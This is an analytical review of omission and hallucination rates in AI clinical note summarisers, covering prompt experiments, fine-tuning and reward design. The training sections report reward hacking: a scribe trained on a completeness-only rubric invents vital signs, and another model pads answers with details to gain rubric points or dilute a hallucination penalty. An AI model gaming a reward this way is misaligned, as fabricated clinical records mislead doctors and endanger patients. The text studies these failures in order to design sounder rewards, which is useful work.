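The study consisted of 18 experiments with 25 notes each, or 450 notes. Nearly all of the consultations came from PriMock, a public set of mock primary-care consultations. Fifty doctors checked the notes for £5 a note, with two doctors reviewing each one. They checked each sentence of the note against the transcript, then each sentence of the transcript against the note. If they disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years of experience decided.

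An average note had 29 sentences and an average transcript 110, a lot for a reviewer to check for £5. The paper does not report how often the reviewers agreed or whether they knew which prompt had produced a note. The senior clinicians who decided the final labels were on the company's own team.

Of the 191 unsupported additions, 82 were fabrications and 56 were negations, meaning statements denying something that had come up in the consultation. Another 33 mixed up separate topics, and 20 gave a cause that nobody had stated. The 2024 preprint by Asgari and colleagues describes one note with a fabricated urgent referral to the emergency department and another that recorded "no other significant symptoms" for a patient who had reported tiredness and feeling hot.

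The reviewers were strict about inference. They considered one clinical assessment accurate but still marked it as a minor hallucination because nobody had said it aloud. This strictness matters more with newer models, which tend to produce plausible but unverifiable content instead of outright fabrications, according to *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026).

More than half of the omissions that the reviewers rated as major concerned the problem that had brought the patient in, such as a racing heart that pointed towards a different diagnosis. About a third concerned the patient's history, medicines or allergies. For example, one note left out that a patient with chest pain smoked two packs a day, and another left out that a patient had no allergies.

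### Why 1.47% and 3.45% are hard to compare

| | Unsupported additions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Errors found | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of 191) | 286 (16.7% of 1,712) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.80 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The rate of unsupported additions is a percentage of the sentences in the notes, while the omission rate is a percentage of the sentences in the transcripts. The transcripts had nearly four times as many sentences as the notes, so the omission rate is only 2.3 times the addition rate, although there were nine times as many omissions as additions.

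The omission rate is a share of all transcript sentences, many of which are greetings, questions or "okay", which no note should include. A chattier consultation would therefore have a lower omission rate even if its note were no better. For the same reason, an omission rate of 3.45% does not mean that recall was 96.55%. Calculating recall would require the number of transcript sentences that belonged in the notes, which the paper does not give.

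Asgari and colleagues conclude that unsupported additions are more likely than omissions to cause harm, because a larger share of them were major errors. This is true of a single error picked at random, but omissions were so much more common that 286 of them were major, compared with 84 unsupported additions.

The unit also affects comparisons with other studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarisation, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The lowest figure is the same as the rate per sentence here. The rate per note from the same data could be as high as 42%, if each of the 191 unsupported additions was in a different note.

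### What each prompt changed

The table shows the comparisons the researchers describe. The figures for Experiment 1 are limits, calculated from the counts for Experiment 8 and the reported direction of change.

| Experiments | Unsupported additions | Omissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | fewer than 8 → 8 (1 major, 7 minor) | more than 84 → 84 (10 major, 74 minor) | Trade-off |
| 3 to 8 | 9 (4 major, 5 minor) → 8 (1 major, 7 minor) | 138 (24 major, 114 minor) → 84 (10 major, 74 minor) | Major errors of both kinds fell |
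| 3 to 5 | 9 (4 major, 5 minor) → 54 (25 major, 29 minor) | 138 (24 major, 114 minor) → 235 (47 major, 188 minor) | Both worse |
| 6 to 11 | 4 → 3 (2 major, 1 minor) | 191 (61 major, 130 minor) → 54 (all minor) | Omissions fell, additions about level |
| 8 to 16 | major ones rose | minor ones rose | Both reported types worse |

Experiment 1 used the prompt from the company's product. Experiment 8 used a longer prompt with a template and a list of style rules. The model had to write in bullet points, keep any quantities, give each medicine with its dose, frequency and indication, and always state whether the patient had drug allergies. It also had to include all important negative findings that the clinician had elicited, such as the absence of fever.

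These rules would likely reduce omissions, since reviewers counted a missing "no allergies" as a major omission and the new prompt asked for that fact by name. The same rules could also add errors, because a model told always to report allergies may do so even when nobody asked about them. The medicine format carries a similar risk. TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell* gives the example of a note that changes a patient's paracetamol from "when needed" to 500 mg twice daily.

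The results fit this account. Major and minor omissions both fell, while unsupported additions, most of them minor, rose slightly. But the style rules were introduced together, so the comparison cannot show which of them caused either change.

The prompt in Experiment 3 told the model that every decision was "life or death" and prohibited it from adding anything absent from the transcript or linking causes to conditions unless the physician had done so. Experiment 8 dropped the "life or death" warning and the rule about causes but kept the ban on added content. It also replaced a general template with a SOAP template and introduced the longer style list. Major unsupported additions fell from 4 to 1 and major omissions from 24 to 10.

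Asgari and colleagues credit the style changes and the option to write "unknown" when information was missing. The second explanation is doubtful, because the prompt in Experiment 3 already included an instruction to write "NOT MENTIONED" for information missing from the transcript. Experiment 8 let the model give a condition's status as "unknown" in the problem list and omit a section if it had nothing to put there. Either change could make the model less likely to fill in fields for which it had no information, but the experiments didn't test them separately.

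Minor unsupported additions rose from 5 to 7, according to the preprint, but the text of the journal article does not mention this. The total therefore fell only from 9 to 8, and the apparent improvement is mostly a change in severity.

In Experiments 6 to 11, the model filled in a fixed structure that software could load into a primary-care record. The prompt for Experiment 6 had instructions to include every problem the patient had mentioned, with its details, but no style rules. Experiment 9 added rules much like those in Experiment 8, including the request for negatives. By Experiment 11, the prompt also concentrated on the main clinical problems and allowed only four headings: description of the problem, history, examination and comments.

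Major omissions fell from 61 to none, minor omissions from 130 to 54, and unsupported additions from 4 to 3. All of these prompts included the instruction to write "NOT MENTIONED" for missing information, so that instruction cannot explain the difference. The improvement probably came from specifying much more precisely what a clinician wanted to see, though the narrower headings may also have helped. Experiment 11 had no major omissions and two major unsupported additions, while Experiment 8 had ten major omissions and one major unsupported addition. Which is preferable depends on how harmful each kind of error is.

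In Experiment 5, the model first extracted a list of short facts from the transcript, and a second call then wrote the note from that list. Major unsupported additions rose from 4 in Experiment 3 to 25 in Experiment 5, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47. The researchers considered the result too poor to be worth assessing for clinical safety.

A likely reason is that the second call could not recover anything the first had missed. Short facts also lose their context. "Chest pain" and "stress at work" may be next to each other in a list even though the patient mentioned them ten minutes apart, which makes a false link between them more likely. Fact extraction does not always do this badly, since FactsR, which also checks and revises each fact, did worse than a single pass on only one of the two kinds of error.

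Experiment 5 also inflates the study's headline rate of unsupported additions. It contributed 54 of the 191 additions (28%) from one-eighteenth of the notes. Without it, the overall rate would be about 1.1% instead of 1.47%, assuming its notes were of average length. Both figures average good prompts with bad ones, so neither is the rate for a product that anyone would have used.

Experiment 16 used a new way of producing notes from a customised template. Major hallucinations and minor omissions both rose compared with Experiment 8, which Asgari and colleagues say highlighted "potential trade-offs". They do not mention any improvement that would make this a trade-off, so on the reported results the new method was worse.

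The researchers also had the model review and revise its own draft. One version made slightly fewer major omissions and minor unsupported additions than Experiment 8. A second call to the model can therefore help when it is used to revise a draft, although it made the results worse when the model had only extracted facts to work from.

### How clinicians' own notes compared

In Experiment 17, several members of the company's clinical team wrote notes from the transcripts, and reviewers checked them in the same way. The clinicians made fewer omissions than the model in Experiment 8 but slightly more unsupported additions.

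Some of the clinicians' additions may have been reasonable inferences. A doctor reading about a cough, a fever and crackles in the chest may write down a diagnosis that nobody named, and strict reviewers would count it as unsupported. The clinicians were also working from a transcript of someone else's consultation, which is not how doctors normally write notes. They couldn't rely on their memory of the patient, though they also didn't have other patients waiting.

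Asgari and colleagues claim in their abstract that better prompts brought major errors below previously reported human rates. This claim depends on an earlier study by Moramarco and colleagues, which found about one error and four omissions in each human-written note. Those human figures include errors of every severity, but Asgari and colleagues compare them with only the major errors in their best experiments, such as 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions across 25 notes.

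Counting errors of every severity, Experiment 8 had 0.32 unsupported additions and 3.4 omissions per note, and Experiment 11 had 0.12 unsupported additions and 2.2 omissions. These are still lower than the human figures, but the gap in omissions is much smaller for Experiment 8. The model and human counts also came from different reviewers. The comparison within the study avoids that problem, and in it the clinicians omitted less than the model.

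### What 25 notes can show

Testing different prompts on the same consultations is a good design, because no prompt can look better simply by getting easier patients. However, some of the errors were so rare that chance alone could produce an uneven split between prompts. If two prompts are equally prone to an error, five errors would split 4 to 1, or more unevenly, 38% of the time.

| Change | Counts | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
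|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8, major unsupported additions | 4 → 1 | 38% |
| 3 to 8, major omissions | 24 → 10 | 2% |
| 3 to 5, major unsupported additions | 4 → 25 | 0.01% |
| 3 to 5, major omissions | 24 → 47 | 1% |
| 6 to 11, all unsupported additions | 4 → 3 | 100% |
| 6 to 11, major omissions | 61 → 0 | practically zero |

The falls in omissions and the damage done by extracting facts first are therefore fairly convincing. The 75% fall in major unsupported additions between Experiments 3 and 8 is not convincing. If the true rates were the ones observed, a study would need about 100 transcripts to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The slight rise between Experiments 1 and 8, which is the study's only example of a trade-off, could also easily be due to chance.

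The same uncertainty applies to Experiment 11, where unsupported additions fell from 4 to 3. Those counts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a ninth of the old rate to more than four times the old rate. The study shows that a prompt can remove many omissions without an obvious increase in unsupported additions, but a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed.

These probabilities assume that errors are independent. In practice, one confusing consultation may cause several errors, which makes the evidence weaker than the table suggests. The result for Experiments 6 and 11 should still hold. Every note that had a major omission in Experiment 6 had none in Experiment 11, and if at least six notes improved in this way, the probability of this happening by chance is about 3%. The evidence would fall short only if all 61 omissions were in five or fewer notes, an average of at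 least 12 per note.

Finding no major omissions in 25 notes also does not show that they are very rare. If 11% of notes had one, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 25. This affects the researchers' safety assessment, which combines an error's likelihood with its worst consequence and, according to TORTUS, assumes that no clinician corrects the note. The lowest likelihood band is for errors that occur less than 1% of the time. One error in 25 notes is a rate of 4%, so only a count of zero can fall in that band, but showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 notes without an error.

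The prompts may also have been tuned to the test, because the researchers revised them after seeing errors on a small set of consultations and then reported the best results on that set. Experiment 18 moved to the ACI-Bench consultations, but the article gives no separate error counts for it. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction* describes a safer procedure of developing a prompt on synthetic notes written by GPT-4o and then testing it on notes written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that the final test contains unfamiliar writing.

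### Newer tests of prompt changes

A larger and more recent study also found that a prompt could reduce omissions without a measurable rise in unsupported additions. Singh, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, used the records of 401 newborns from an intensive care unit in India. They revised their prompts 15 times, using the omissions from earlier versions to decide what to change. Omissions fell significantly, from 2.48 to 1.81 per patient. Unsupported statements went from 0.095 to 0.072 per patient, a change that was not statistically significant, and contradictions stayed at 0.095.

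They also compared entire methods of generating the summary, from a single general prompt to a separate prompt for each section followed by a search of related notes to fill in missing sections. The table counts contradictions as unsupported additions.

| Method | Omissions per patient | Unsupported additions per patient |
|---|---|---|
| One general prompt | 5.12 | 0.16 |
| A prompt for each section | 3.00 | 0.48 |
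| Search for missing content added | 2.76 | 0.08 |
| Final summary in a standard template | 3.16 | 0.16 |

Replacing the general prompt with one for each section reduced omissions by about two per patient but tripled unsupported additions. The search step then reduced both. It could draw on other parts of the same infant's record, and its instructions prohibited inventing numbers, dates or doses. In the final version, omissions were 38% lower than with the general prompt, and unsupported additions had returned to their original level.

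The sample behind this table may be small. Every rate is a multiple of 0.04, as it would be with 25 patients, and in that case the trade-off is an increase from 4 unsupported additions to 12. GPT-4o mini both wrote the summaries and scored them, using a list of 72 items that clinicians had defined, so it may have missed its own mistakes. Some of the improvement over the 15 revisions may also have occurred because the prompts came to suit the scorer. The paper is also inconsistent about unsupported content. On this measure, the AI summaries score lower than the clinicians' in the discussion but higher in the results.

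Results from a small test may not carry over to ordinary use. Experiment 11 had three unsupported additions across 25 notes, so at least 22 notes had none. TORTUS reports that in later production use, its automatic checker found only about a third of notes free of them before correction. The checker may flag things that doctors would accept, and real consultations are messier than mock ones. TORTUS also describes the notes it checked as already known to contain errors, so it is unclear which notes the one-third refers to.

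Automatic correction raised the share of notes without detected unsupported additions to 86%. The fastest setting deletes the unsupported text, which the company concedes can lose clinical context. For instance, deleting the sentence about paracetamol twice daily would remove a false dose, but also the fact that the patient takes paracetamol. The company does not report how many omissions the corrections caused.

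## What training and reward design do to both kinds of error

Training, unlike prompting, changes the model itself. A developer can train a summariser by giving it example summaries to imitate, or by letting it write its own notes and rewarding the better ones. Both methods affect how readily the model states something doubtful, so they help set its operating point, the combination of omissions and unsupported additions it produces, even if the developer never considers it.

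### Imitating summaries that go beyond the source

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example summaries by raising the probability it gives to each word of the reference summary, given the source and the words before it. Suppose a reference tells a patient to take 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day, but the source does not mention a dose. To predict that number, the model can only learn that such summaries often state a dose and that 1,000 mg is a common one. It may then write 1,000 mg for a patient who takes a different dose.

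Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested whether removing unsupported facts from the training examples would help. They used records from a Boston hospital, treating the brief hospital course as the source and the plain-language discharge instructions as the summary. Two sixth-year medical students checked 100 summaries written by doctors and marked 286 unsupported phrases, including 52 conditions and 34 details about medication. Most were probably not mistakes, because the doctors could draw on the rest of the record and on what they knew of the patient.

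The researchers then removed or replaced each marked phrase by hand, which gave them an original and a cleaned version of the same 100 examples. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on each version and tested GPT-4 with five original examples in its prompt, with five cleaned ones, and with none. The two students checked the summaries for 20 new patients, in an order that hid which model had written each one.

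| Model and examples | Unsupported additions per summary | Missing key facts per summary | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 98 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 159 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165 |

Cleaning the training examples reduced Llama 2's unsupported additions by 40% and left its omissions almost unchanged. There is no obvious reason to expect a trade-off, since the deleted phrases had not helped the model learn to find facts in the source. Unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medication details from 9 to 1. Statements that contradicted the source went from 3 to 4, so cleaning seems to have made the model less likely to fill gaps but no better at interpreting the source correctly.

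The models are now old, and the test covered only 20 patients. The number of additions varied so much between summaries that the drop for Llama 2 is only about 1.5 standard errors if the two sets are treated as independent. Comparing summaries of the same patients should make the evidence somewhat stronger. For GPT-4, additions fell from 14 to 8, a change Hegselmann and colleagues call marginal.

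A later experiment on the same task suggests that training a model to imitate clinicians' summaries can do more harm than good. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, clinicians who did not know which system had written each summary counted 29 unsupported or contradicted statements from Llama 3.1 8B when it was only prompted, and 57 after it was fine-tuned on summaries written by clinicians. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and medications from 1 to 8. The clinicians' rating for relevance fell slightly, from 3.23 to 3.03 out of 5, but their rating for fluency rose from 4.05 to 4.53, which is a concern because a reviewer may trust a well-written summary more.

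The researchers also tried training on pairs of summaries. Software flagged possibly unsupported text in a draft, and the model revised the draft in response. They then trained the model to favour the revision using direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred text in a pair more likely relative to the other. Unsupported or contradicted statements fell from 29 to 15, and the relevance rating rose from 3.23 to 3.90.

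The instructions for revising plausibly explain both improvements. The model was told to correct or remove unsupported text and to add any clinically important fact the draft had left out. The preferred summaries should therefore have had fewer errors of both kinds. Contradictions stayed at 8, however, so the whole improvement came from fewer unsupported statements.

### How a reward ranks the same three notes

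In training with rewards, the model writes several notes for the same consultation, a scoring method gives each one a number, and training makes notes like the high scorers more likely. This does not require a reference summary to imitate. The trade-off the model learns between omissions and unsupported additions therefore depends on how heavily the scoring method penalizes each.

Suppose ten facts belong in a note and the model writes three versions. Each supported claim states one of the ten facts.

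| | Short note | Medium note | Long note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 4 | 8 | 14 |
| Supported claims | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Unsupported additions | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Support precision | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| F1 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

A reward for recall alone ranks the long note first and the short note last, because it does not penalize unsupported additions. A reward for precision alone reverses the order, and a note containing only "chest pain" would score as high as the short note. F1 ranks the medium note first, with the long note a close second despite its five unsupported additions.

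### Rewarding completeness alone

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, show what can happen when a reward counts only completeness. Several of them work for Abridge, which sells an ambient scribe. Their small scribe model, Qwen3-4B, wrote notes from ACI-Bench consultations. A second model, Qwen3-8B, was the auditor and scored nine elements of each note 0, 1 or 2: the chief complaint, history of the present illness, review of systems, past history and medication, vital signs, examination, results, assessment and plan. The reward was the total score divided by 18.

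The rubric covered whether the note documented each element, but not whether the transcript supported its contents. In one consultation, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked "completely normal", but the note gave a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72, a respiratory rate of 16, a temperature of 98.6°F and an oxygen saturation of 98%. The auditor gave the note 18 out of 18. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, compared the same note with the transcript, counted six invented values (blood pressure counts as two) and 12 unsupported claims, and rated the note's quality at 0.5 out of 1.

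Dandapanthula and colleagues studied how to repair such a rubric before training on it. They had another model rewrite it using eight notes, the auditor's scores and Terra's criticisms. In one version, the notes came from the untrained scribe. In the other, which they call envelope sampling, they first trained a copy of the scribe against the flawed rubric and took the notes from that copy, somewhat favouring those the copy was unlikely to produce.

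They then trained the original scribe against each revised rubric and tested it on 16 new consultations. The table combines three runs, and every row after the first covers 192 notes. Completeness is the original auditor's score, quality is Terra's rating, and severe fabrication means at least three invented numerical vital signs.

| Notes used to revise the rubric | Training updates | Completeness | Quality | Severe fabrication |
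|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.830 | 0.651 | 1.6% |
| From the untrained scribe | 32 | 0.839 | 0.663 | 0.5% |
| From the untrained scribe | 64 | 0.860 | 0.589 | 15.1% |
| From the untrained scribe | 128 | 0.875 | 0.563 | 19.8% |
| Envelope sampling | 32 | 0.831 | 0.659 | 0.5% |
| Envelope sampling | 64 | 0.846 | 0.666 | 2.1% |
| Envelope sampling | 128 | 0.852 | 0.658 | 1.0% |

Training with the rubric revised from the untrained scribe's notes raised completeness by 0.045, less than one point out of 18, but made severe fabrication about 12 times as common. The higher completeness score may not mean fewer omissions, because the auditor could give credit for invented content. At 32 updates there was still no sign of trouble, so a short trial of the same training would have looked like a success.

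The 19.8% estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 4.7% to 42.2%, and one run produced 26 of the 38 severely fabricated notes. The only run trained against the original rubric did worse, with severe fabrication in 15 of 64 notes (23.4%).

A simple model of training helps to explain how a rare error becomes common. If π(x) is the original probability of a note and r(x) is its reward, the trained model gives the note a probability proportional to

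π(x) × exp(β × r(x))

where β sets how strongly training pursues the reward (it is not the β in F-beta). Going from 1.6% to 19.8% multiplies the odds of severe fabrication by about 15, which needs a difference in β × r of only 2.7. Actual training follows this formula only roughly, but the lesson is a useful one. An error that hardly matters in the untrained model can matter a great deal if the reward favours it.

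The flaw is also hard to find because it is rare. If 1.6% of ordinary notes are severely fabricated, a sample of eight has about a 12% chance of including one. The rubrics rewritten from ordinary notes penalized unsupported claims, but too weakly. One of them gave no points to a note without vital signs but generally allowed up to one point for a section containing a false claim, so a note with invented vital signs could still score higher than one that omitted them. The rubrics from envelope sampling gave no points for invented vital signs.

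The exact sampling method seems to matter less than looking at notes from a model that has already exploited the reward. When the researchers took all eight notes from the trained copy without favouring unlikely ones, 1 of 192 notes had severe fabrication after 64 updates, compared with 4 for envelope sampling. Quality was slightly higher, at 0.680 against 0.666.

An earlier version of the experiment used different models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the strong grader and 1,600 notes for each condition. Severe fabrication rose from 0.8% to 22.1% with the original rubric and fell to 0.2% with envelope sampling. But 65% of the notes in the envelope sampling condition still had some substantive fabrication, down from 72% before training.

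No physician graded the notes in either version. Terra's criticisms guided the revised rubrics, and Terra then scored the results, so the experiment mainly shows that training can bring a small model's notes closer to what Terra rates highly. The fabrication figures are more convincing than the quality ratings because invented numbers are fairly easy for a grader to count.

Evidence from outside medicine is similar. *MaxIM* (2026) trained a summariser of chatbot conversations with rewards for keeping enough information and for staying consistent. Without the consistency reward, the contradiction rate was 6.48% instead of 4.27%.

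### Rewarding recall and precision together

Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, used a reward that counts both kinds of error. They work for Oracle Health AI and adapted the claim-by-claim scoring of DocLens, but used the conversation as the standard instead of a clinician's note. GPT-4o extracted a list of claims from each conversation once, before training, and this list was the standard for recall. Precision here means support precision. The reward was

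Reward = 10 × 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall + ε)

which is F1 on a scale of 0 to 10, with a tiny ε to prevent division by zero. One version of the training also had a gate that set the reward to 0 whenever F1 was below 0.6.

Llama 3.1 8B wrote three notes for each conversation. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then made notes with rewards above the average of the three more likely and notes with rewards below it less likely.

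The three notes in the earlier example would earn 5.7, 7.8 and 7.5, for an average of 7.0. Training would discourage the short note, which is 1.3 below average, and encourage the medium and long notes, which are 0.8 and 0.5 above it. With the gate, the short note would earn nothing and the average would fall to 5.1, leaving the medium and long notes 2.7 and 2.4 above it. The gate therefore discourages an accurate but incomplete note much more strongly, and it encourages the long note almost as much as the medium one. A model trained on a combined reward could still learn to add unsupported claims, because including some claims that are more likely to be wrong than right can still raise F1.

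In practice, both components improved. Jhaveri and colleagues trained on 800 examples from a public set of medical conversations and tested on another 200. They also tested on ACI-Bench, which they had not used in training.

| Test set and training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same set, none | 0.844 | 0.646 | 0.732 |
| Same set, F1 reward | 0.899 | 0.692 | 0.782 |
| Same set, F1 reward with gate | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.780 |
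| ACI-Bench, none | 0.886 | 0.652 | 0.753 |
| ACI-Bench, F1 reward | 0.908 | 0.697 | 0.788 |
| ACI-Bench, F1 reward with gate | 0.896 | 0.696 | 0.782 |

On the first test set, the share of unsupported claims fell from 15.6% to 10.1%, and the share of missing claims from 35.4% to 30.8%. The gate gave similar results after two passes through the training data instead of three. On ACI-Bench, it lost more than half of the small gain in precision.

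The recall figures include every claim that GPT-4o extracted, whether or not a clinician would want it in the note, so the reward could encourage the model to record unimportant facts. The tests also used the same scoring method as the training, so some of the improvement may reflect learning what GPT-4o accepts. No clinicians took part, but GPT-5 compared the notes as a separate check and found fewer omissions and fewer hallucinations after training. It preferred the trained model's notes for completeness and brevity. The abstract says that it preferred them for factuality too, but the results section describes the two sets of notes as almost equal on factuality.

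Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) reused the claim-based reward in *ASCRIBE* and compared it with other ways of training the same small model, Gemma-4-E4B. They trained the model on 300 Thai outpatient consultations and tested it on 50 others. The recall column below covers only important facts, meaning those that affect the diagnosis or treatment or that every record must contain.

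| Training | Support precision | Recall of important facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 46.6% |
| Imitating reference notes | 75.1% | 57.3% |
| Reward for sharing word sequences with the reference | 86.8% | 40.2% |
| Claim-based reward | 83.5% | 70.3% |
| ASCRIBE prompt and reward | 87.1% | 71.2% |

Imitation reduced one kind of error and increased the other, while the word-sequence reward did the reverse. The claim-based reward raised recall by almost 24 percentage points and lowered precision by about one. Its benefit in this study was nearly all in recall, unlike in Jhaveri and colleagues' tests.

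ASCRIBE improved both recall and precision. Its prompt has the model list the facts in the conversation, quote the evidence for each fact and label the fact's clinical importance before writing the note. Its reward scores the list and the labels as well as the note. The prompt and the extra rewards each increased precision slightly, so supervising how the model selects facts may help it avoid unsupported ones.

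These results also come from model graders, which the researchers had checked against one physician. The two claim-based methods trained on the same scores that the table reports. The benefit may be smaller with real transcripts. On a second test set, support precision for these methods was about 87% to 90% with transcripts typed by people. With transcripts produced by speech recognition, support precision fell to 72.7% for ASCRIBE's reward and to between 65.1% and 69.9% for the claim-based reward. The larger commercial models, which had not received this training, generally lost less precision.

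### Penalising hallucination

*Baichuan-M3* (Baichuan-M3 Team, 2026) explains why simply subtracting points for unsupported additions can fail. Its model conducts medical consultations and gives health advice rather than summarising records. The checking system therefore compares claims with clinical guidelines and other medical sources instead of a patient's record, and a hallucination is a medical statement that those sources refute or do not clearly support.

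The team's previous model had learned from rubrics, and once it met the common criteria it began adding rarer clinical details to gain a few more points. This increased the risk of hallucination. The obvious remedy is a reward such as

R = R_task − α × (hallucinated claims ÷ all claims)

where R_task is the rubric score and α is the strength of the penalty. A model can reduce this penalty without correcting anything. If 2 of its 10 claims are false, adding 10 true but trivial ones cuts the rate from 20% to 10%. It can also say less and avoid difficult subjects, which in a clinical summary would mean more omissions.

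To discourage padding, the team grouped claims with similar meanings and gave each group a weight equal to the claim's greatest similarity to any sentence in the response. This should stop a model from diluting its errors by repeating itself, but it may not stop other kinds of padding. A trivial claim with a sentence to itself will closely match that sentence and could receive a high weight.

The protection against excessive caution is a gate that makes the penalty depend on the rubric score:

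R = R_task + λ × R_fact

λ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−50 × (R_task − 0.85)))

R_fact penalizes the model by the weighted share of claims that the checker refuted or could not confirm. Less than 1% of this penalty applies at a rubric score of 0.75, half at 0.85, and more than 99% at 0.95. Training therefore focuses first on making answers useful and later on making them accurate.

In the team's comparison of training methods, rewarding the task alone gave the highest score on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded by rubric, but the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. The plain penalty lowered that rate but also greatly reduced the task score. The gated reward reduced hallucination to about 3.5% and kept most of the task score. For the finished model, the gated reward lowered the share of refuted claims from 4.68% to 2.45%, while the HealthBench score fell from 66.2 to 65.1.

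Models also did the grading here. During training, a small model extracted the claims to be checked, but it found only about 73% of the claims that GPT-5 found in the same responses. Training would not have penalized errors in the missed claims. The final test used GPT-5 to extract claims and ran new searches for evidence, so it is a better check than the training scores.

The gate can also encourage a model that cannot reduce its errors to make its answers slightly less complete. If a fifth of the weighted claims are wrong, an answer with a rubric score of 0.80 receives a total reward of 0.78, but one with a score of 0.90 receives only 0.72. The small fall in the HealthBench score suggests that this was not a serious problem for Baichuan-M3, but it could be for a summariser with a higher error rate.

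## Reading error counts from hospital and scribe studies

The experiments on prompts and training changed one summariser and counted its errors before and after. Hospital and scribe studies usually compare different models or products, or compare a model with physicians. Most find more omissions than unsupported additions. Reviewers in these studies differ in what they look for, what they can check and how strict they are, so two studies can report very different error rates for summarisers of similar quality.

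### Models compared on the same records

In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, Urquhart, Ryan and colleagues (2024) gave three systems the notes from six intensive-care stays in Galway, Ireland. Each stay had between 15,000 and 61,000 words of notes. Three clinicians listed the important events of every stay, 100 in total, and other clinicians counted how many each summary included. The lengths in the table are averages calculated from the published word counts.

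| System | Score for events included | Hallucinations | Accuracy rating (1 to 5) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, through its programming interface | 41.5% | 4 | 2.3 | 513 |
| ChatGPT | 19.2% | 0 | 1.8 | 454 |
| Llama 2 | 16.5% | 0 | 1.3 | 304 |

GPT-4 was the most complete system and the only one that hallucinated, as expected if there is a trade-off. Urquhart and colleagues suggest that the other two made fewer factual statements and so had fewer chances to hallucinate. This is plausible for Llama 2 but less so for ChatGPT, whose summaries were only 12% shorter than GPT-4's even though they scored less than half as well on events.

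The hallucination counts of zero are also doubtful. The evaluators noticed errors about organ failure and life support in the output of one of the two systems with a zero count, and those errors are unsupported additions whatever the evaluators called them. GPT-4 also had the highest accuracy rating, although the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

Chance could also explain why all four hallucinations came from one system. If the three systems were equally prone to hallucinate, this would happen about 4% of the time. Two of the four were the same mistake about different drugs, and counting that mistake once raises the probability to 11%.

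Williams and colleagues' comparison of two models on 100 emergency notes does not fit a trade-off.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with an inaccuracy | 10% | 36% |
| Summaries with a hallucination | 42% | 64% |
| Summaries with an omission | 47% | 50% |
| Summaries with no error | 33% | 10% |
| Median length in words | 235 | 369.5 |

GPT-4 made fewer unsupported additions and did not omit more, even though its summaries were about a third shorter. The difference in omissions is too small to count as an improvement.

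Summary length probably explains much of the difference in hallucinations. If errors occur at random, the shares in the table imply about 2.3 hallucinations per 1,000 words for GPT-4 and 2.8 for GPT-3.5-turbo, so GPT-4 was only slightly less likely per word to invent something. It was clearly better at reporting what the note contained, with 0.4 inaccuracies per 1,000 words compared with 1.2 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

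The researchers' preparation of the notes also caused some of the hallucinations. Software had removed identifying details from the notes, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations (31%) filled in the resulting gaps. These included the invented stroke, which the reviewing physician rated the most harmful error in the study. Intact hospital notes would not have these gaps, though an inaudible word in a recording could leave a similar one.

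Another 24 hallucinations were about follow-up or advice on when to return. Williams and colleagues note that this content was often appropriate for the patient. When they excluded these hallucinations and the filled gaps, the share of GPT-4 summaries with no error rose from 33% to 47%.

Both studies used models from 2023, so their error rates are historical. Comparisons between systems within each study are still useful because those systems received the same records.

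### Counts from deployed tools

Studies of tools built into hospital software use more realistic records, but their methods for finding errors are often weaker. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians in San Diego tried Epic's chart summariser on recent patient records and left written comments on 147 summaries. There were 46 comments about missing information and 5 about hallucinations or other wrong information.

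These are counts of comments, and nobody checked every summary against its source. In one case, a cardiology note described a patient's aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) as severe, but the summary called it moderate. A physician would notice the error only by opening the note or knowing the patient. The same is true of most omissions, so both counts are probably too low, and the true ratio may be higher or lower than about nine to one.

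The omissions also had more than one cause. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens for the notes and summary combined, and 27 comments concerned technical limits of this kind. In another case, the summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note the tool had summarised. The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Newer models can process far more text, which should help with the length limit but not necessarily with omissions of information that was in the input.

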